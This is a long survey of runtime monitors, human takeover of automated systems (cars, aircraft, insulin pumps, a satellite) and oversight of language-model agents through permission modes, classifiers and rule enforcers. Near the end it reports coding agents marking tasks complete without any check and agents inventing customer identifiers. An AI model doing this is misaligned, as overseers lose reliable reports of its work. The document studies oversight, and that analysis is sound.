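Researchers often report how well a monitor's scores separate normal from abnormal cases across all thresholds. A working monitor uses only one threshold, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, so its false-alarm rate at that threshold matters too. On this measure, recent monitors perform far worse than the 99% and 1% in the example.

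*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) describes an anomaly monitor for fleets of automated vehicles. The monitor catches 23.4% of anomalies when it gives false alarms on 1% of normal cases, and 52.9% when it gives them on 5%. To catch 95% of anomalies, it gives false alarms on 52.8% of normal cases. The paper concludes that the monitor still works within a strict limit on false alarms. That is reasonable if engineers use it to collect odd cases for study, but a car that relied on it to decide when to give up control would miss about three in four anomalies at the 1% setting.

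*TRIM* (2026) monitors a network that locates objects in three dimensions. Its strongest version has a false-alarm rate of 24% when it catches half of the errors, 64% when it catches 90%, and 76% when it catches 95%. At 99%, every version tested has a false-alarm rate between 92% and 95%, so the alarm is on almost all the time. Using several successive frames helps a little. In one comparison, using eight frames instead of one lowered the rate from 83% to 77% when catching 95% of errors.

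In the runway experiment, the network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The table shows what share of those errors each monitor caught and what share of all images it rejected.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envelope (position and angles) | 23% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar image | 20% | 19% |
| Signs of error inside the network | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

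A monitor that rejected 10% of images at random would, on average, catch 10% of the network's errors. The envelope monitor and the unfamiliar-image monitor did barely better than random rejection, while the monitor inside the network did nearly twice as well. With all three running, the network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

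These figures are a somewhat unfair measure of two of the monitors. The envelope monitor is meant to enforce the design limits, whether or not the network would have worked outside them, and the researchers deliberately kept the unfamiliar-image monitor simple. The latter caught every error on images with heavy artificial noise, but only because it rejected every such image. With a moderate frosted blur, the network failed on 39% of images, and this monitor caught fewer than one in six of the failures.

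Robot arms have the same difficulty when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studies arms run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A detector reads the model's internal values and estimates the risk that the task will fail. Engineers set its alarm threshold from earlier runs, which works only if new conditions resemble those runs. The researchers therefore also trained and calibrated the detector on deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions.

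The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are true. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Test | Existing detector | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation, model π0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, model OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real arm, model π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, model π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

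SAFECAST improved every score, but in one of the two tests on a real arm, an always-on alarm would have scored higher. Such an alarm does well on this measure when more than half of the trials fail, as they did here, but it would be useless for a robot that rarely fails. The detectors' scores are averages over nine thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. Rajaprakash and colleagues concede that their detector may still get worse under changes that the altered scenes did not include.

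### How Japan lost Hitomi

Japan launched the X-ray satellite Hitomi in February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency, reconstructs what happened from the satellite's data and from simulations:

1. At about 04:10, after a turn toward a new target, the control software had a large error in its estimate of how far its rotation sensor was drifting. A star tracker, which works out the satellite's direction from the stars, normally corrected such errors quickly. This time it briefly lost its lock, and the error stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour.
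2. The satellite was still, but the software calculated that it was rotating and used the reaction wheels to stop it. This set the satellite rotating.
3. By about 04:14 the star tracker was working again, but its correct readings now differed from the calculated direction by more than one degree. The software rejected all readings that differed by this much, so it never corrected itself.
4. About six hours later the wheels reached their limit, and the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. Staff had uploaded thruster settings with the wrong signs four weeks earlier, without testing them in the simulator. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels broke off.

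The one-degree rule protected the satellite from occasional noise in the star tracker. But a mismatch can mean that either source is wrong, and the rule always discarded the star tracker's reading.

A sun sensor that did not depend on the faulty model could have exposed the error, because the panels were turning away from the sun. The designers had left it out of the fault detection because its field of view was narrower than the satellite's normal range of angles, so it might have caused needless switches to safe mode. They used the calculated direction of the sun instead, which depended on the same wrong estimate.

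Ground staff did not catch the problem in time either. Ground stations received data showing an abnormal attitude three times, first at 05:49, nearly five hours before the satellite broke up. The designers had relied on ground staff to watch for repeated rejections of the star tracker, but JAXA found that nobody had communicated the procedure properly. The agency now wants independent measurements, such as the sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels, to trigger safe mode when star-tracker data is unusable.

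### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion.

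The company's later answer to the state regulator is consistent with that account and more detailed. Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests to remote staff rose far above their usual number, replies took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

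The backlog also affected emergency services. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

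Each car's request may have been justified, but the arrangement worked only if few cars sent requests at once. The plant could have the same problem. If the lights fail and twelve robots request approval together, an operator who needs a minute per request reaches the last robot after eleven minutes. A plan based on one request every eight hours would not prepare the operator for this.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges in requests for remote help. It can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out", as a Waymo director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This in effect raises the threshold for asking for help when the streets are unusually disorderly. Whether that is safe depends on how often remote staff had told a car not to go. If they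 almost never did, most of the requests were false alarms. Waymo did not give that number in its statement or its answer to the regulator.

### What each position can rely on

A proof about a robot's decisions does not help if the alarm that should trigger them is never raised. The Hitomi satellite's software, for example, was following its rule when it rejected the correct readings.

The case for run-time guards is currently stronger when a sensor measures the danger directly, as a laser scanner measures distance, than when a neural network has to recognise the danger in an image.

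The evidence is worst for systems that set their own level. They rely on a model of what they can do, and that model can become inaccurate without triggering an alarm. A needless drop in level can also cause harm, even though Gordon showed that removing options preserves proved properties. For example, a car that waits at a junction for permission can block an ambulance.

If people order every change of level, a person rather than the machine must recognise when one is needed. Hitomi's ground staff had the data but did not act on it in time. Supporters of leaving these changes to people can reasonably ask that operators get measurements that do not pass through the robot's own model. Whether a person can take over in time once alerted is a separate question.

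Supporters of testing can settle how well a monitor works. The plant would fix the threshold in advance and run the robots as usual. Afterwards, testers would determine when each robot had left its envelope, using instruments that the monitor does not use, such as a gauge for the floor's grip. They would then count missed exits and false alarms per hour, measure how late each alarm came, and record how many robots raised alarms at the same time.

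The false-alarm rate is quick to measure, because every hour inside the envelope is a trial. By the 3/r rule, 300 hours (12.5 days) without a false alarm give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% per hour. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of exits takes about 300 exits without a miss. If an exit happens once in 1,000 hours, collecting 300 takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years for one robot. Testers can stage exits instead. Someone who did not build the monitor should choose them, because its builders are likely to pick the conditions they designed it for.

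## Whether a person can take over in time

When the inspection robot raises a correct alarm, the operator still has to take control before something goes wrong. Every approach to verifying such systems depends on this at some point. The platoon agent that Kamali and colleagues verified ends by returning speed and steering to a driver. A guard on a surgical robot may have no fallback except the surgeon. A robot that learns which level of autonomy to use needs a person whenever it chooses level 1 or 2, and a plant that extends autonomy in steps has someone watch the robot during its first 1,000 hours. People who decide on every change of level may also have to take the controls at short notice. If a person needs forty seconds to take over but has only ten, the arrangement is unsafe, however good the rest of the evidence is.

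### From the alarm to steady control

A person who takes over has to notice the alarm, understand the situation, decide what to do, act, and then bring the machine back under stable control. Acting includes preparation, such as putting down a phone and moving hands and feet to the controls. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) count a takeover as complete when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Most researchers do the same, so published takeover times usually leave out the return to stable control.

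People who have only been watching a machine are worse at taking over, a problem researchers call being *out of the loop*. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) traces it to wandering attention, poor feedback from the machine, and the lower engagement of people who aren't doing the task themselves. Better automation can make the problem worse, because an operator whose robot has not needed help for months has little reason to watch it and little practice driving it. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation does, but the National Academies consider the improvement generally too small to solve the problem. Clearer displays help only once the person is looking at them.

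There is less evidence on how long someone can monitor an automated system before they become slower to take over. Zhang and colleagues expected the duration of automated driving to affect takeover times but left it out of their analysis because many studies did not report it.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how much some conditions changed the average within the same study. The last three rows are each based on five or fewer studies.

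| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s |

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it shows how long drivers chose to take, not how fast they could have taken over. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that 26 drivers in a Southampton University study took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

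A faster takeover is not necessarily a better one. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Emergencies might explain part of this, since Zhang and colleagues found that drivers react sooner in urgent situations. But in the 51-study review, urgent requests were associated with longer takeover times, which conflicts with their finding.

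Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average. In one experiment they cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If these times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for skewed data, about 8% of such drivers would need more than seven seconds and about 1.2% more than ten. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep. The averages they report also leave out drivers who never responded.

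Drivers take much longer to regain stable control than to make their first response. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 drivers in a simulated car that controlled its own speed and steering on a motorway. For about ten seconds after the automation switched off, the drivers made few steering corrections. They then overcorrected for another 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering didn't settle until 35 to 40 seconds after the switch-off. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers 313 metres in ten seconds and about 1.25 kilometres in forty.

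Merat and colleagues compared automation that switched off every six minutes with automation that switched off when drivers looked away from the road for too long. They judged that drivers regained control better in the regular condition and concluded that expecting the change helps. But drivers in the other condition were, by design, inattentive when the change came, so the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of distraction.

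### What the car must do if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157* governs cars that keep their own lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, a car that requests a takeover must keep driving itself in the meantime and must intensify its warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least ten seconds after the first request. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². If it had not already slowed down from 130 km/h, it would travel 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s².

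The regulation also requires the car to check that someone is available to drive. The car must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also monitors signs such as blinking and head movements. If the car has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car requests a takeover. After a driver falls asleep, the car might therefore drive itself for 55 seconds before it starts to stop.

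Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, so it is enough for most drivers' first response, but drivers in Merat and colleagues' simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. The regulation allows for this by making the car the last safeguard rather than the driver, although a car with a severe failure may be unable to meet every requirement.

This safeguard protects a sleeping driver better than a startled one, because the system switches off when the driver overrides it. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and overrides the system has to drive without it for the half-minute in which their control is still unsteady.

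### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge while the autopilot flew the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

1. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, probably because ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The flight-control computers also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law".
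2. The co-pilot at the controls said "I have the controls", raised the nose and made large, rapid movements to left and right. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law.
3. At 2:10:51, a continuous stall warning began, which meant that the wings were close to losing lift. The co-pilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept raising the nose.
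4. The captain returned at about 2:11:42. In the next few seconds the stall warning stopped because the recorded speeds had become invalid, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
5. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The co-pilot was moving the controls within seconds, so this takeover was quick by the usual measure, but the crew never understood the situation. The BEA found that they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and did not recognise the stall. Its report, as quoted in FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*, attributes the excessive control movements to the "startle effect" and emotional shock. A lack of training in high-altitude handling made the movements worse.

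The crew had to take over from the autopilot just as the flight controls switched from normal law to alternate law, which meant the same movement of the stick could have different effects. In normal law, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft. Alternate law has fewer protections of this kind, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains, so the pilots had less protection when they started flying by hand.

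The instruments added to the confusion. The flight director, which shows pilots how to move the controls, disappeared from the displays and reappeared several times. According to AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), the pilot may have been following its commands to climb. When he finally did the right thing and lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. A pilot who trusted only the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

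### Insulin pumps that return to manual mode

Some machines give people much longer to take over. A hybrid closed-loop insulin pump uses readings from a blood sugar sensor to adjust the background dose of insulin by itself, while the wearer enters meals. When it can't continue automatically, it returns to manual mode and delivers insulin at preprogrammed rates, and the wearer has to make any corrections.

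*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial with Medtronic's 670G pump, lists conditions that make the pump leave automatic mode. The pump does so when blood sugar is above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 mg/dL for three hours. It also does so after four hours at its maximum dose or 2.5 hours at its minimum, followed by 1.5 hours at a fixed safe dose. The wearer can use those 1.5 hours to deal with the problem, while a driver has ten seconds.

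The trial recorded 1,194 exits from automatic mode. High blood sugar caused 359 of them, and wearers switched the mode off 171 times. The researchers could not identify the reason for 317. Like the autopilot's disconnection, an exit caused by high blood sugar gives the person control when the task is already difficult.

How often hybrid closed-loop insulin pumps return to manual mode varies widely. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* reports on children and adolescents followed for three months. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports a trial of a newer pump, and *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users in everyday life.

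| Users | Exits per person per week |
| --- | --- |
| Children and adolescents, first two weeks | 8.4 |
| The same group, third month | 4.2 |
| Newer pump, adolescents in a trial | 1.6 |
| Newer pump, adults in a trial | 1.1 |
| MiniMed 780G, everyday use | 0.9 |

In everyday use, users started slightly more than half of the exits. In the trial of the newer pump, about a quarter of exits happened overnight. Participants averaged 1.2 exits a week, so each had on average roughly one night-time exit every three weeks. The programmed dose makes this far less dangerous than a sleeping driver, but nobody adjusts the dose until the wearer wakes up.

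Some people gradually use automatic mode less. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found that time in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months. Repeated returns to manual mode may be one reason.

### Searching for mistaken beliefs

A pump wearer who doesn't notice that the pump has left automatic mode may go on believing that it is adjusting the dose. This is an example of *mode confusion*, in which a person expects a machine to behave as if it were in a different mode. Engineers can search for mode confusion with formal methods by modeling the machine as one automaton and the operator's belief about it as another. A model checker then looks for any sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

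Suppose the inspection robot changes level by these rules:

1. If the operator moves the joystick, the robot goes to level 1.
2. If the operator presses "resume", the robot goes to level 3.
3. If nobody touches the joystick for 30 seconds at level 1, the robot returns to level 3 by itself.

The operator knows the first two rules but not the third. The pair (3, 3) means that the robot is at level 3 and the operator believes it is. Moving the joystick leads to (1, 1). If the operator then leaves the robot standing to make a phone call, the third rule leads to (3, 1), and the robot drives off while the operator expects it to stay still. The search finds this fault in two steps. It also shows that the opposite error, (1, 3), cannot occur under these rules.

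The designers could add a tone to announce the automatic change, but this removes the fault only if the model assumes that the operator always hears it. A better fix is to have the robot switch to level 2 after 30 seconds and wait for approval. The robot's level and the operator's belief still differ, but the robot does not drive by itself at either level. The property to check is therefore that the robot never moves on its own while the operator believes it can't, which allows harmless mismatches.

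John Rushby applied this method to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002). In a simulated flight, a crew had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. As the aircraft approached that height, the autopilot switched to the mode that levels it off. The captain then adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled that mode, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. Rushby modelled the autopilot and a pilot's simple expectations of it, and the model checker automatically found the mismatch between them. This shows that the search can find a real problem, but because researchers already knew about this one, it doesn't show how many unknown problems the search would find.

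In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* (1998), Butler, Miller and colleagues built a formal model of a business jet's flight guidance system so that engineers could examine how its modes change. Working from the design lets engineers look for confusing behaviour before a pilot encounters it, though the paper's results were interim.

The result depends on how well the second automaton models a real person. On Air France 447, one co-pilot correctly named alternate law within seconds, so a check that only compared mode names might have found no disagreement. The model would also need to include what the pilots expected the aircraft to do in that mode. Even then, it would not show how long a startled person takes to correct a mistaken belief.

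### Passing a drone between ground stations

Control can also pass from one person to another. If one ground station releases control of a drone before the next station confirms that it has control, a lost message can leave nobody in charge. If the first station waits for a confirmation that gets lost, the operators at both stations may believe they are in charge.

Rodrigues (2024), in *Formal Analysis of an Authority Transfer Protocol for UAVs*, used the model checker NuSMV to examine a protocol for this kind of handover. The drone flies beyond its operator's sight, and control passes between stations while the drone is within range of both. The analysis covers start-up, the mission and the handover. Rodrigues built three successive versions of the model, deriving new requirements for the second and third.

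The properties use two kinds of temporal logic. *Linear temporal logic* describes what must happen in every run, such as every handover request eventually getting an answer. *Computation tree logic* can also describe what remains possible, such as a station being able to regain control from any state the system reaches. The second property matters after a lost connection, when an answer may never arrive but the system must still be able to recover.

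A correct protocol ensures that the new station has authority over the drone, but not that its operator is ready to fly it. People also need a protocol when they share a machine directly. On Air France 447, one co-pilot took control and the other took it back almost immediately without saying so. Later in the flight, both moved their sticks at the same time, according to the flight recorder.

### What better design can do

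Supporters of human fallback can reply that these failures come largely from poor design. The driving studies partly support this, since warnings by sound or vibration, practice, and a ban on handheld devices all shorten takeover times. Under the UN regulation, the car's own screens must stop showing entertainment as soon as the car asks the driver to take over. The National Academies cite studies in which short periods of manual control kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. Voluntary handovers may also help, since they improved Army aviators' understanding of what the computer was doing.

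Liang and colleagues propose adapting the warning time to the driver. The car would predict how long the driver needs to respond and add a buffer for regaining control. In the studies they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended warning times left another 6 seconds. Much earlier warnings may not help, because drivers can mistake them for false alarms.

The proposal requires the car to know how quickly a driver will respond before asking the driver to take over. Liang and colleagues say that cameras that track attention and sensors that measure mental state are still emerging, and they call for more tests of how large the buffer should be. Formal verification could show that a car always gives ten seconds' warning of a known motorway exit, but researchers would have to measure people's responses to find out whether ten seconds is enough.

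The evidence is weakest for rare takeovers. The one-second improvement with practice came from people who had already taken over once in the same experiment, not months earlier. If designers make takeovers rarer, people will get less practice. By the 3/r rule, it takes about 3,000 takeovers without a failure to show that drivers fail to respond in time in fewer than one takeover in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of 4,556 participants can't provide that evidence because its averages exclude people who did not respond.

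Insulin pumps could supply much more data. At 0.9 exits each per week, the 4,120 users of the MiniMed 780G produce about 3,700 exits a week. However, a count of exits does not show how quickly anyone noticed or whether they responded correctly.

A machine that can wait safely, as the inspection robot can beside the leaking valve, avoids much of the problem. For a car or an aircraft at speed, designers could keep some protection active for about forty seconds after the person takes the controls, since the person may need that long to regain steady control.

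## Whether the methods work for agents built on language models

A *language-model agent* uses a large language model to choose each action, and it acts by calling *tools*, which are programs that do things such as run a command, edit a file or send a message. Nobody can list in advance what such an agent might do, and people often approve its actions without looking closely. These problems are harder than a slow handover, which is rarely the main problem because most such agents can wait for a person as safely as the inspection robot can wait beside a valve.

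### Permission modes

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has several *permission modes*, and its user can switch between them during a session. Three of them differ in who reviews an action before it happens:

- In manual mode, the user approves each action, apart from kinds of action that the user has already allowed by a rule.
- In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.
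- In bypass mode, nobody reviews the actions.

Manual mode corresponds to the inspection robot's level 2. In the other two modes, the agent is at level 3 while the user watches and at level 4 when the user stops watching, so the mode alone does not determine the level.

A user who switches modes in Claude Code is using adjustable autonomy. Auto mode is also slightly adaptive, because the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

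### How people grant and withdraw autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

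Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and a count of interruptions does not show whether users interrupted in time. The agent also limited its own autonomy. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. All these figures come from one company, whose model classified much of the data.

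Later figures give less reason to rely on approval. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

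The classifier allowed only six of the commands that the testers refused. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the person would have added almost nothing. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. The result still matters because auto mode hands the decision to a person after three blocks in a row, and that person is probably a weaker check than the classifier, although three blocks may make them more alert.

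Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This may be because they read plans more carefully than single commands, which would support delegating by plays, or because the plans are wrong more often.

### Where the older methods fail

Fisher, Dennis and Webster's proofs about a robot's decisions depend on a small program with written plans and a short list of possible perceptions. A language-model agent has neither, since its choices come from billions of numerical weights and its perceptions can be any text.

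The agent's actions are open-ended too. A tool that runs typed commands can do almost anything the computer can do, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 different twenty-word commands. The same request can also lead to different actions, because the software usually picks each word partly at random, so one successful test shows little. By the 3/r rule, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that the agent mishandles a request less than 1% of the time, and the result covers only that request.

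*AutoSpec* (2026) calls verifying agents built on language models before deployment "intractable". Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and reached a similar but narrower conclusion. Checks before deployment can work when engineers fix the agent's workflow in advance, but none of the studies applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

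### A rule in front of each tool

A run-time guard still works, because a tool call has a fixed form even if the reasoning behind it does not. Suppose the plant has a language-model agent schedule its inspection robots, and one of the agent's tools changes a robot's autonomy level. The plant could require that

□(set_level(r, 4) → ♦approved(r, 4)),

where r is any robot and ♦ means "at this or some earlier moment". The guard keeps a log of approvals and refuses to raise robot 7 to level 4 unless an operator has approved it for robot 7. Like the robot's braking guard, it works whatever gives the commands, provided that the agent has no other way to change the level.

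As written, the rule has no time limit, so an approval given days earlier would still satisfy it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic in which the rule can include a limit, such as ten minutes.

The permission modes also suit model checking. A model of Claude Code's fallback rule has to track only the mode (three values), the number of consecutive blocked actions (zero to three) and the total blocked in the session (zero to twenty), for at most 3 × 4 × 21 = 252 states. A model checker could quickly verify that the agent never acts without approval after a third consecutive block.

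### Three systems that enforce rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a household robot pours water, the software checks whether the target is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, and stops the robot if it is not. The software can also respond by asking the user, running a predefined action, or having the language model reconsider. A rule that asks the user lowers the autonomy level for a single action.

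*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls and the data in them. One rule lets a customer-service agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A logic solver checks each proposed call against the earlier ones. If the call breaks a rule, the language model has to generate another.

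*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof before the agent acts. The language model writes a plan as a diagram of states and conditions. Dafny, the proof tool Cardoso and colleagues used for the rover, checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules. A monitor then checks each call, because the agent may depart from its plan.

In the table, "Before" means without any enforcement. For Agent-C and Soteria, a task counts as completed only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule.

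| System | Test | Rules obeyed, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | Simulated household robot | Hazardous tasks carried out: up to 79% in a category → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% (safe tasks) |
| Agent-C | Customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| Soteria | Airline service, Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
| Soteria | Long tasks with files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

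The perfect scores are weak evidence of safety. Agent-C and Soteria block any call that breaks a rule, so a lower score against the same rules would have meant a bug. Safety depends on whether the rules express the policy correctly, and He and colleagues had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing their results. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the main bottleneck. On one benchmark they cite, GPT-4o wrote formal planning problems with valid grammar 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models should do better.

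He and colleagues also tested their components separately on the airline tasks, which allows a rough comparison between proving a plan and monitoring its execution. With GPT-5.4-mini, proving the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10. There were 12 after adding ready-made sub-plans and none after adding the monitor, so the monitor prevented most of the violations. The plan probably helped the agent recover after a block, but none of these configurations had the monitor without a plan, so the plan's contribution is unclear.

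### What enforcement costs

Enforcement can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes even when it increases the number completed safely. On the long file and document tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 without enforcement, five of them with no violations. With Soteria, it completed eight, all with no violations. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the average cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80.

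Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found a much worse trade-off. Their checker intervened in up to 94% of episodes, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. Agents rarely recovered after being blocked, and many violations involved made-up customer identifiers.

This result is stronger evidence about weak checkers and weak agents than about formal rules. The agents ran on two fairly small models, and the checker used the same language model as the agent. After three refusals, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. Agent-C's rule about who owns an order would have caught a made-up identifier that did not match the order.

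General-purpose rules can raise many false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues applied five such rules, including one that requires approval before any destructive action, to recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on agents but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. These recordings contained no approvals, so the rules treated every risky kind of action as unapproved. To enforce rules about approval, a plant must therefore reliably record each approval, its time and the action it covers.

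Some conditions cannot be written as formal rules. *Sapien* (2026) defines which sequences of tool calls an agent may make, but leaves some conditions in plain language for a language model to judge, so there is no proof that those conditions hold.

### Evidence for each level

Several proposals would require an agent to qualify for autonomy, much as Tate and colleagues would license a robot. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) give each office agent an operating envelope that includes permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and an autonomy level. At the lowest level the agent only makes suggestions, and at the highest it acts alone and reports afterwards. Each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark.

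Tuan and Sanyal call this requirement an axiom. It is a sensible design choice, but no experiment has established how much more evidence one level needs than another. Their pilot compared ways of writing the scenarios. A method based on a structured description of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for one based on invented types of user. The rule-based method's advantage over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No one has tested whether agents that pass such a gate behave better in use.

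Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, also propose evidence gates, and their measurements show why an agent's own reports are poor evidence. They estimate that in 45 real coding sessions, 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended with no independent check, such as a test, after the last edit. Agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, 186 of them without a check in between. The unchecked work may have been fine, but a gate that counted those items as successes would promote an agent based only on its own report. Soei records the evidence but leaves enforcement for later.

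Demotion has had more practical use than promotion. Claude Code's return to manual approval works much like the automatic demotion in *The Digital Apprentice*, though it responds to blocked actions rather than the quality of the work. Anthropic does not report how often this demotion happens or how much harm it prevents. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions at random, any three actions in a row would have a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the limit of three consecutive blocks, but an agent would reach the limit of twenty total blocks after about 2,000 actions. An agent could therefore lose its autonomy in a long session without doing anything wrong.

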